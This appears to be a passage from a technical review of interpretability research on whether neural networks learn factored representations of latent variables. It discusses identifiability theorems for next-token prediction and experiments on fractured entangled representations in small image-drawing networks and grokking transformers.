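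Just before the last feedforward block, the network represented object identity and relative position largely independently. Ferry and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object from tokens at all relative positions but one, and it made no errors when tested on the position left out. Classifiers for relative position were more than 80% correct on an object left out of their training. These tests show that a linear classifier can decode each factor in new combinations, but they do not measure the angle between the two factors' representations.

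The network also used the object information to fill in hidden tokens. When the researchers replaced the part of a hidden token's activation that encoded its object with the part that encoded another object, the network filled in the other object's token. After the last attention layer, this required swapping only the 10 to 20 most relevant of the 64 units, or about 40 units if they were chosen at random. Swapping along a single suitable direction also often worked, so the object code did not line up with the neuron axes.

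The softmax argument does not explain this result, because the hidden token depends on the combination of object and position, so its logits are not a sum of one contribution from each. A more likely reason is that the network infers the two factors from different evidence and combines them only at the end. The experiments are consistent with this, since information about the token's identity had little causal effect around the last attention layer and became critical only after the last feedforward block.

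Ferry and colleagues made an architectural change that may have helped. They kept positional information in a separate matrix and supplied it to every attention and feedforward block, rather than adding it to the residual stream at the start. The matrix held each token's position on the board, not its position within an object, so the design did not guarantee the result, but it did remove a competing signal from the stream.

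Some boards contained composite objects, each made of several simpler ones. With the same architecture, the masking used in the training task determined whether the network represented these composites. When the masks hid scattered tokens, the network developed no linearly separable code for the composites, because the simpler objects supplied enough information to fill the gaps. When the masks sometimes hid a whole simpler object, the network did develop such a code.

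Left-to-right prediction therefore does not seem necessary for separating factors. Its effect on how completely factors separate is unknown, because the two studies differ in data, architecture and tests. A direct answer would require training the same transformer design on the same sequences, once with each objective.

### Replications and large language models

The closest thing to a replication found less clean separation between factors. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a three-layer, 128-dimensional transformer on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, again with 432 combined tokens but with different process settings. Simplex, Shai's organisation, supported the work, so it is not fully independent. Groups of sparse autoencoder features matched all five factors, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61 (range 0.31 to 0.89). But Levinson also reports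 "cross-component entanglement", meaning that the principal components that best displayed one factor also separated the symbols of at least one other.

This does not necessarily contradict Shai and colleagues, because principal component analysis can mix orthogonal factors of similar variance, as in the rotated code of colour and position. Shai and colleagues avoid this problem by varying one factor at a time, which Levinson did not do. The low $R^2$ values may also be due as much to the sparse autoencoder as to the transformer. Applying the same measurement to both networks would show whether they really differ.

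*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight states shifted the model's activations at every token, in a different direction for each state. The variable usually kept its state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring state on a ring. A transformer with 110 million weights was then trained only on this text. A linear readout from the transformer's activations identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text had been made.

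The readout matched the ideal observer's probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A transformer trained on text in which the variable jumped between all eight states at random reached 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising the states and only a small part from learning how they followed one another. The experiment shows that a transformer can track a hidden factor amid everything else in a text. It doesn't show that a transformer represents two such factors separately, because Jerpelea planted only one.

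Levinson also searched a language model, Gemma-2-9B, for triangles and similar shapes like those that predictive vectors form. The search found 13 candidate groups of features. In five, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was true of none of three randomly assembled groups. Steering along one of the five, which seemed to track grammatical person, also changed the model's text in the expected direction. For most of the other groups, steering worked no better than for the random ones. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, partly because nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text.

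Shai and colleagues expect factoring to matter even more in large models, because a joint representation of everything that varies in natural text would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has. This is a good reason to doubt that large models use full joint representations, but a weaker reason to expect orthogonal subspaces, since a network could also save space by mixing factors, dropping some of them or storing them in superposition. The tests on Gemma and on the planted variable each involve only one factor at a time, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

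## Does next-token prediction guarantee that latent concepts are recovered?

Experiments with planted factors cannot show what happens with ordinary text, whose factors are unknown. Identifiability theorems instead assume that a model predicts perfectly and show what its representation must share with those of other models or with the latent variables. The impossibility theorem for unlabelled pictures does not rule out such results, because each next token acts as a label for the text before it.

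### Two models with the same predictions

Let $f(x)$ be the vector that enters a model's final linear map after the context $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the vector that this map holds for the token $y$. The logit of $y$ is the inner product of the two, so the softmax gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that two models of this form with the same predictions have the same representation up to a linear map. Suppose that a second model, with vectors $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$, gives every token the same probability as the first in every context. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

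$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)=\tilde f(x)\cdot\big(\tilde g(a)-\tilde g(b)\big).$$

If the representations have $M$ dimensions, $M$ pairs of tokens give $M$ such equations. With the differences between token vectors as the columns of the matrices $L$ and $\tilde L$, these become

$$L^\top f(x)=\tilde L^\top\tilde f(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde f(x)=(\tilde L^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x).$$

The matrix on the right does not depend on $x$, so a single linear map turns all of one model's context vectors into the other's.

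The last step works only if both matrices are invertible. This is the diversity condition, which requires at least $M+1$ tokens whose vectors differ in $M$ independent directions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so it should meet the condition easily, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* An image classifier with ten classes cannot meet it if its last layer has more than nine dimensions.

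Roeder and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two networks trained separately on the same text, each with a two-dimensional representation. A fitted linear map placed one network's points almost exactly over the other's. They also report that representations were closer to linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training.

The theorem relates models to each other, not to the latent factors. Two models could satisfy it while both encoding colour $c$ and position $p$ as $(cp,\ p)$, and no linear map recovers the colour from that code.

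### Directions that the softmax ignores

Without the diversity condition, part of the representation is unconstrained. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens, whose vectors are $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The first coordinate of $f(x)$ adds the same amount to all three logits, so it cancels in the softmax. Changing that coordinate in any way, for instance by adding a wave to it, therefore leaves every prediction the same. Two models can thus make identical predictions even though no linear map relates their representations.

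Their general theorem covers this case. Two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the logits. The full representations can differ in dimension as long as these parts have the same dimension. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that accurate token predictions therefore do not guarantee that methods that feed a model's hidden vectors back into it are reliable, because those vectors can drift in directions that don't affect the logits.

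Some linear properties depend only on the effective part, and these hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. The main example concerns a text $s$ followed by a question $q$, such as whether the text is in English. A model represents the question linearly if there are a fixed matrix $A_q$ and vector $a_q$ such that

$$f(sq)=A_q f(s)+a_q$$

for every text $s$, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. The logits for "yes" and "no" after the question are then linear functions of $f(s)$. A linear probe on the text alone can therefore recover the relative probabilities of the two answers before the model has read the question.

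The all-or-none theorem shows that, for perfect predictors, whether a question has this property depends on the distribution of the text and not on the architecture, provided that the directions involved belong to the effective part. It doesn't show that any question has the property.

The guarantee is weaker for parallel directions. In many language models, the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" is roughly parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that two such steps are parallel within the effective part exactly when the log-ratio of one pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the other pair's log-ratio in every context. Outside the effective part, the steps can point in any direction.

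Yet researchers often find parallel steps when they apply principal component analysis to the complete vectors. Large distortions in the ignored directions would dominate the analysis, so real models seem to contain little distortion. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these models may meet the diversity condition, or that the training algorithm or architecture may favour undistorted representations. They did not test either explanation, so architectural bias remains a possible cause.

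### Nearly perfect predictions

Real language models never match the distribution of text exactly, partly because the softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context, including tokens that never occur in that context.

Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly equal representations. They measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability, weighted by one model's probabilities. In their construction, one model's contexts form clusters around the token vectors, and a second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. As the token vectors grow longer, both models assign almost all the probability to the same token in each context, and the divergence approaches zero. The two arrangements do not change, however, and no linear map relates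 them.

The proof of linear identifiability uses the log-ratios of all tokens, but the divergence hardly depends on the rare ones. Suppose one model gives each of two tokens a probability of one in a million, while another gives them one in a million and one in a billion. The divergence from the first model to the second is only about 0.000006 nats, but the log-ratio of the two tokens differs by 6.9 between the models.

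Nielsen and colleagues also observed this problem in practice, in CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how log-ratios vary, and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations. Low training loss alone therefore does not justify applying the theorem, and a network's size may affect how closely the theorem describes it.

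### Recovering the latent variables of a classifier

To connect a representation to latent variables, a theorem has to assume how those variables generate the data. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that each picture comes from a point $z$ on a unit sphere. Each class $c$ has its own unit vector $v_c$, and the points of that class cluster around it with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,v_c\cdot z}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. All classes are equally common, their vectors spread out in every direction, and a continuous generator turns each $z$ into a different picture. Bayes' rule then gives

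$$\ln\frac{p(a\mid z)}{p(b\mid z)}=\kappa\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot z.$$

These are the log-ratios of a softmax model whose context vector is $z$. Roeder and colleagues' argument therefore applies, with the true source of the data replacing the second model. If a classifier reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting labels, its representation must be a linear function of $z$.

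A stronger result holds for instance discrimination, in which every training picture has its own label. If the network also scales each representation to length 1, the map from $z$ to the representation must be a rotation or a reflection, because a linear map that keeps every point on the sphere cannot stretch any direction. If the network scales the label vectors to length 1 instead, and there are enough varied classes, the map is a rotation or a reflection combined with an overall change of size.

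Training recovered the latent variables almost as well as the theorem predicts in low dimensions. In simulations with 100 classes, a linear readout recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.998 for five dimensions, 0.972 for ten and 0.821 for twenty. With very tight clusters ($\kappa=50$), $R^2$ fell to 0.655, though the data still met the theorem's assumptions. $R^2$ was 0.996 when Gaussian clusters replaced the assumed ones, but fell to 0.854 with a Laplace distribution.

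Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the category of an object in standard disentanglement datasets, then used linear readouts to predict the other factors. On Shapes3D, the correlation between the predicted and true object size was 0.21 from the raw pixels, 0.89 from a fully connected network and 0.99 from a convolutional one. Across the datasets, the convolutional network did better on eight of the eleven factors. They attribute this to an inductive bias suited to images.

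The theorem does not explain these results, because it assumes that every latent direction changes the odds between some classes. The disentanglement datasets contain every combination of factors, so an object's size gives no information about its category. A perfect classifier could discard the size, so something else must have preserved it. The baseline was raw pixels, so the comparison also does not show how much of this information an untrained network would have preserved.

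The photograph experiments used a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained to classify ImageNet. Linear classifiers recovered most of the human-labelled attributes, such as unusual texture or shape, significantly better than chance. The convolutional network did slightly better, but its tested layer had 2,048 activations and the transformer's had only 768, so the difference is weak evidence that convolution works better than attention.

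### Discrete concepts behind text

A theorem about text needs different assumptions about the data. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) assume instead that a list of discrete concepts $c$, which may depend on one another in any way, generates both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c).$$

The result is easiest to derive when each token reveals the complete combination of concepts behind it, $c(y)$. Only one term of the sum then remains for each token, so

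$$\ln p(y\mid x)=\ln p(c(y)\mid x)+\ln p(y\mid c(y)).$$

The last term does not depend on the context. If the tokens are diverse enough, the representation must be a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts:

$$f(x)=A\,\big[\ln p(c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b.$$

The bracket contains one entry for every combination of concept values.

Tokens rarely reveal this much, and in general the formula has an additional error term. Liu and colleagues prove that this term becomes small as the context and next token together come closer to determining the concepts, provided two further conditions hold. One condition is that exchanging certain tokens for one another hardly changes the log-probability of any relevant combination of concepts. By Bayes' rule, the odds between those tokens must then be nearly the same for all these combinations. The tokens can therefore reveal little about which combination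 is true, which makes the approximate result less informative than the exact one. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar formula by assuming that the context alone almost determines the concepts, a strong requirement in the middle of an ambiguous sentence.

Even the exact formula doesn't guarantee that every concept is linearly decodable. Twelve binary concepts have 4,096 combinations, and $A$ compresses their log-probabilities into the model's dimensions, which can lose information. The formula is more useful if the concepts are independent given the context. Their log-probabilities then add, and the representation becomes a sum with one contribution from each concept, much like the factored representations that Shai and colleagues found.

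In simulations with binary concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, which is what the theory predicts. This held for several patterns of dependence between the concepts.

Liu and colleagues also tested language models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families with word pairs for 27 binary concepts, such as pairs that differ only in gender. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired representations and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier's weights lined up much more closely with the difference for its own concept than with the differences for other concepts. The theory predicts this pattern, but so do many other accounts, because a classifier trained on a few pairs tends to point along their difference, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

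They then used the classifiers to evaluate four kinds of sparse autoencoder. For each concept, they looked for the feature that correlated best with the classifier's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for every kind, so single features matched these concepts only partly.

### Where concept directions come from

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive the directions of individual concepts. They assume that concepts are binary and that each combination of values has its own token. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, when the next word will name the ruler of a kingdom, the context fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

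Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ in only one concept, such as gender. In a context $x$ that leaves gender open, with context vector $f(x)$, $\Delta\cdot f(x)$ is the log-odds of the two genders. If the concepts are independent, these odds are the same for royal and ordinary people. The king-queen and man-woman differences then have the same inner product with every such context vector, so their projections onto the subspace spanned by these context vectors are equal.

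Other contexts fix the concept, and the odds there should be infinite. A softmax can only approach this by making inner products larger and larger. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training. If $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the vectors of two contexts that fix the concept at 1 and at 0, each difference $\Delta$ has the loss $e^{-\Delta\cdot w_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot w_0}$. For very small steps, gradient descent changes it by

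$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=e^{-\Delta\cdot w_1}\,w_1-e^{\Delta\cdot w_0}\,w_0.$$

The movement depends on the other concepts only through the current value of $\Delta$, and it always lies in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_0$. All the differences for one concept grow without limit, and their directions converge to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

For example, let $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_0=(-1,0)$, and let two differences start at $(0,\ 0.5)$ and $(0,\ -0.5)$. Their first coordinates both grow as $\ln(1+2t)$, while their second coordinates stay the same. The angle between them shrinks from 180 degrees to 11 by $t=74$, but takes until about $t=11{,}000$ to halve from there. Gradient descent therefore aligns the directions quickly at first and then very slowly.

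If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equally long, the difference $w_1-w_0$ ends up pointing in the same direction as $\Delta$, so the token and context vectors share one direction for the concept. These theorems cover only a simplified part of next-token prediction, with one concept at a time and an exponential loss.

In the same model, if two concepts such as gender and tense are independent, learning the tense from the context leaves the odds of each gender unchanged. The resulting change in $f(x)$ is therefore perpendicular to the token difference for gender. If token and context directions also match, the directions for gender and tense are perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues caution that tokens in real models may not reveal their concepts and that token and context directions may match only partly.

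In the simulations, with three to seven concepts and one dimension per concept, the differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when they depended on each other, which the theorem does not predict. Training with the optimiser Adam produced similar linear directions. The simulated models were lookup tables, with a freely adjustable vector for each context and each token, so the linear and nearly orthogonal directions appeared without attention, recurrence or any hidden layer.

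In the language model LLaMA-2, token differences for the same concept were partly aligned, and those for different concepts were almost orthogonal. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence was also better aligned with token differences for related concepts than with those for unrelated concepts. These similarities were lower than in the simulations, as one would expect from less controlled data.

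### What a linear map can destroy

Most of these results leave a linear map undetermined. To see what such a map can do, take the ideal code $f=(c,\ p)$ for colour and position, and let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Af=(c+p,\ p),\qquad (A^\top)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A model that uses $Af$ instead of $f$ makes the same predictions if it also multiplies every token vector by $(A^\top)^{-1}$, because $(Af)\cdot\big((A^\top)^{-1}g\big)=f\cdot g$. For a disc with $c=0.5$ and $p=0.2$, a token with the vector $(1,\ 0)$ has a logit of 0.5. In the new model, the disc's vector is $(0.7,\ 0.2)$ and the token's is $(1,\ -1)$, so the logit is still $0.7-0.2=0.5$.

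Both factors stay linearly decodable from $(c+p,\ p)$, but the code is no longer orthogonal or axis-aligned. If $A$ were a rotation by 45 degrees, the code would lose only its axis alignment. A loss that depends only on the predictions cannot distinguish these codes. The grade each theorem supports therefore depends on which maps it does not rule out.

| Result | What it connects | Grade it supports |
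|---|---|---|
| Roeder and colleagues | Two models with the same predictions | None alone, but a factor that is linearly decodable in one model is so in the other |
| Marconato and colleagues | The effective parts of two such models | Linear decodability of the answer to a question, in all such models or in none |
| Reizinger and colleagues, ordinary classification | Representation and latent variables | Linearly decodable |
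| Reizinger and colleagues, individual labels and vectors of length 1 | Representation and latent variables | Orthogonal |
| Liu and colleagues | Representation and log-probabilities of concepts | Linearly decodable, if the map preserves the concept |
| Jiang and colleagues | Token pairs that differ in one concept | A shared direction for each concept, and orthogonal directions for independent concepts if token and context directions match |

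None of the theorems supports axis alignment or depends on attention or recurrence. They apply to any network with the right outputs, as does the multi-task theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, and Roeder and colleagues explicitly include both LSTMs and transformers. They also leave the earlier layers unconstrained, as does the softmax argument for independent factors, so architecture could still matter there.

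Fixing the length of the vectors is the only design choice in these theorems that strengthens the recovery guarantee. Transformers usually normalise their last vector too, but then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which can skew the directions again.

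## Does gradient descent produce fractured representations instead?

The identifiability theorems constrain only a network's last representation, so two networks with the same outputs can compute them in very different ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce a disorderly computation, which they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if several disconnected, redundant pieces of the network handle the same concept, such as addition, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism that does not interfere with the others.

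### Two networks that draw the same skull

The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron has one activation per pixel, so researchers can display all of its activations as a picture, or map.

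Some of these networks come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and saw a new generation with random changes to the underlying networks. The networks started small and grew as the site's algorithm, NEAT, altered weights and occasionally added neurons and connections. Users could continue from pictures that others had published. The site set no target picture, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

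Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network, whose connections skipped irregularly between layers, into a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained this layered network from random weights by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

The two networks' neuron maps look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its maps are distinct, because many neurons pass earlier results forward. The trained network's maps form an irregular patchwork of fine detail that hardly resembles a skull, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

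The researchers also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple, whereas in the trained network a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

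A simple example shows how networks with identical outputs can respond differently to a sweep. Suppose that a picture's brightness is $|x|$, so the left and right halves match. One network has a neuron that computes $|x|$ directly. Another adds two ReLU neurons:

$$|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

If one output weight is raised from 1 to 1.2, the first network draws $1.2\,|x|$, which is still symmetric. The second becomes brighter on one side only, because it computes the two halves independently. More generally, if the later layers receive $x$ only through $|x|$, no change to their weights can break the symmetry.

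### Checks with other bases and with ReLU

A disorderly set of neurons could still contain an orderly representation in a different basis, as in the rotated code for colour and position. Kumar and colleagues therefore applied principal component analysis to each layer of the trained skull network. The maps of the components looked slightly more organised than the maps of the neurons, but much less organised than the evolved network's maps.

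Since this tests only one alternative basis, they also moved whole columns of weights in random directions. Random directions favour no particular basis for a layer's outputs, so if the trained network were merely a rotated copy of the evolved one, both should respond in much the same way. Again, the evolved network produced meaningful, symmetric changes, while the trained network produced distortions.

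Fracture does not require the unusual mixture of activation functions, including sines and Gaussians, that the layered copies inherit from the evolved networks. Standard networks with only ReLU also learned irregular maps for all three pictures. Their maps for the skull contained recognisable skull shapes overlaid with fine patterns that cancelled out at the end. The mixture may still have helped the evolved networks, since a single Gaussian neuron is enough to make a pattern symmetric, and there were no evolved ReLU networks for comparison.

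### Human taste and single pictures

Weight sweeps favour the evolved networks because Picbreeder also changed weights and let people choose among the results. A network was likely to have more descendants if changing its weights produced appealing variations rather than noise. The sweeps therefore measure a property that users had indirectly selected for.

Kumar and colleagues accept that human taste probably mattered. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, long before any image looked like a skull, and they suggest that people are drawn to such regularities. They present Picbreeder only as evidence that much better representations of the same picture exist, not as a better training method. The example shows that a low training loss does not guarantee an orderly representation, but it is weaker evidence about how gradient descent compares with other methods that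 receive no human guidance.

One older result suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder pictures, without human selection. These networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original networks. This is only weak evidence that fracture is not unique to gradient descent, because a larger network is not necessarily more fractured.

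A further objection is that each network learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture is the network's response to all of its 65,536 inputs, so it corresponds to everything a language model can do, not to one of its answers. This is a fair point about coverage, but the mouth in a single skull picture never changes size, so its size can't be identified from the data as a separate factor. A network can isolate that factor only through some bias, which Picbreeder's users supplied.

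More varied data might therefore solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two, four or trillions of skulls, and accept that its representation might eventually become unified. But they worry that subjects at the frontier of knowledge will always have few examples, so fracture could persist where new ideas matter most.

### Examples from language models

Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs of fracture in how language models behave. When they asked GPT-3 for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked for the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 in all three trials. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums.

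GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the same researchers report that GPT-4 answers correctly for every kind of object. In their newer examples, from early 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the words in the same positions in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

These examples are now mainly of historical interest, and they were never strong evidence of separate mechanisms. Each rests on a few trials, and the paired tasks differ in more than their subject. For instance, replacing words at fixed positions can make a sentence ungrammatical, a problem that doesn't arise with numbers. A model could also make addition errors by giving the wrong inputs to a single addition procedure. Success on these tasks would not count against the hypothesis either, since the trained skull network produces perfect outputs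 from a fractured computation.

Studies of internal computation are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer that was trained on moves in the board game Othello and tracked the board with many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

### Depth and wiring

The evolved networks also have few connections, while the layered copies allow gradient descent to use every connection between neighbouring layers. Kumar and colleagues tried to train the original sparse architecture from random weights, but all three runs got stuck before they reproduced the skull.

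Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the layered network's weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which encode the evolved wiring, and drew the others at random before training. With suitable settings, training with the Adam optimiser produced partly symmetric neuron maps but never recovered the evolved solution.

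They also developed similarity-based pruning, which needs no evolved network to copy. It compares the neuron maps within each layer to find each neuron's closest match. If the two are similar enough, it removes one at random. The network then trains further, and the process repeats. For the skull, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric maps. Three standard pruning methods that left similar numbers of weights did not have this effect on the maps, so sparsity alone does not explain it.

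To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight by 0.5 and had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, compare the pictures before and after. The compositional score is the fraction of weights that pass this test. The evolved originals appear to have the highest scores in the table.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
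| Similarity-based pruning with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same, with more internal iterations in Muon | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved originals | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

It is unclear what these scores measure. According to the main text, a weight passes if the altered picture still shows the same object. Under the prompt in the appendix, it passes if the picture changes meaningfully, such as when a part appears or disappears. An alteration with no visible effect would pass the first test and fail the second. The zeros fit the second test better, because a network with hundreds of weights would normally have at least a few that hardly affect the picture. The ranking matches how the neuron maps look, but the exact values deserve little confidence.

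The score was surprisingly sensitive to depth and peaked at a different depth for each picture. For the skull, the best depth was 12 layers, and the organised maps disappeared at 11 or 13. Do and colleagues found that pictures whose files compress less tend to need more layers, but they allow an error of six layers either way, so this rule can only narrow the search for the best depth.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It holds that orderly solutions make up a shrinking share of all solutions as a network grows wider or deeper than necessary. For a task with $P$ basic parts, the ideal depth is

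$$L^*=\lceil\log_2(P+1)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A best depth of 12 would require at least 2,048 parts, but the evolved skull network has only 24 distinct neuron maps, for which the formula gives a depth of 5. The theory also states that nearly all solutions at the ideal size are orderly, while the paper's own table puts their share at 0.26% for a task with three parts.

The same study includes a first test of whether more data helps. When one network had to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture, pruning no longer produced organised maps. But these pictures have few parts in common, so the result doesn't show what would happen with many different skulls.

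In feedforward networks, architecture seems to affect whether gradient descent finds an orderly solution. The optimiser also matters, since Muon scored more than twice as high as Adam on the same architecture. Do and colleagues did not test convolutional networks or transformers.

### Rewarding regular representations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) left the architecture alone and changed the training objective. Their method, introduced in *Are UFOs Real?*, adds a "unified factored organizer", a small autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the main network's activations through a very narrow passage. The main network minimises

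$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets its importance. This rewards the main network for activations that are easy to compress. The method first rescales the activations to a fixed variance, so the network can't reduce the error just by making them smaller.

The autoencoder trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best, for example the best quarter. If it trained on all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones, reducing the pressure on the main network to change. One version compresses each neuron's activations across many inputs, and another compresses a whole layer's activations for one input.

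On the butterfly, both versions produced more symmetric neuron maps than ordinary training on the same architecture. The results varied with the random seed, and even the successful networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Sheppard and colleagues judged the representations by eye and did not report weight sweeps. The version that compresses single neurons also produced many near-duplicates. Because redundancy is part of the definition of fracture, a representation can become more regular without becoming unified.

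A second experiment measured the effect on learning. In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a network fits its training examples early but starts to solve new ones only much later. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and recorded when it first solved at least 99% of the rest. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, this took a median of 98,000 steps over eight runs. The table shows the medians after adding an autoencoder.

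| What the autoencoder compresses | Learns from the best reconstructions | Learns from everything | Fixed random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| A layer's neurons for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

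The best version was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone, and selective learning helped in every row. But an autoencoder with fixed random weights also gave a two- to threefold speed-up in the last two rows, so part of the benefit may come simply from forcing activations into few dimensions.

The size of the speed-up depends on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues tuned their method by trial and error, but chose a weight decay that made the baseline generalise reliably after about 100,000 steps. A baseline tuned for speed might have narrowed the gap. The step counts also exclude the compute used to train the autoencoder. Without weight decay, the best version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of 114, but two of its eight runs did not generalise within four million steps.

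Since the architecture stayed the same, these improvements come from training. They suggest that gradient descent can reach more regular representations without human selection or an open-ended search. But a regular representation can still be entangled. For example, the skewed code $(c+p,\ p)$ for colour and position is as smooth as $(c,\ p)$. The experiments did not test whether separate factors occupied separate directions.

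### How a network can be both factored and fractured

These findings are compatible with the evidence that transformers represent independent factors in nearly orthogonal subspaces, partly because the data differ. In the sequences that Shai and colleagues used, accurate prediction itself favours a factored code. But when a network learns to draw a single skull, the loss is the same whether it reuses the left half of the picture or learns the right half separately.

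Training can even prevent entanglement when a task requires several latent variables. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares recurrent networks that accumulate evidence about such variables. A fully trained network kept its beliefs about the variables factored as evidence accumulated, whereas they became entangled when training changed only the input and output connections.

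The amount of data may matter in large models too. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly, low-dimensional structures that language models use for counting and for the days of the week. They also cite a test in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that preserved the meaning. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and sparsely covered ones in a fractured way, but they did not test this.

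The networks also differ in architecture. Those that draw pictures are feedforward networks without residual connections, while a transformer reuses part of its computation by applying the same weights at every position in a sequence. Kumar and colleagues accept that such weight sharing could reduce fracture or make it worse. None of these studies compares a transformer with a feedforward network on the same task, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

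"Factored" also has two meanings here. Shai and colleagues examined where the activations lie, whereas Kumar and colleagues examined how the weights produce them. Suppose that a network computes the disc's position $p$, which ranges from −1 to 1, as

$$p=\text{ReLU}(p)-\text{ReLU}(-p),$$

and stores the result in a direction perpendicular to the one for colour. A linear probe recovers the position perfectly, and the two subspaces do not overlap, so the representation is factored. But raising one of the two output weights to 1.2 stretches the positions on one side only, so the computation is fractured.

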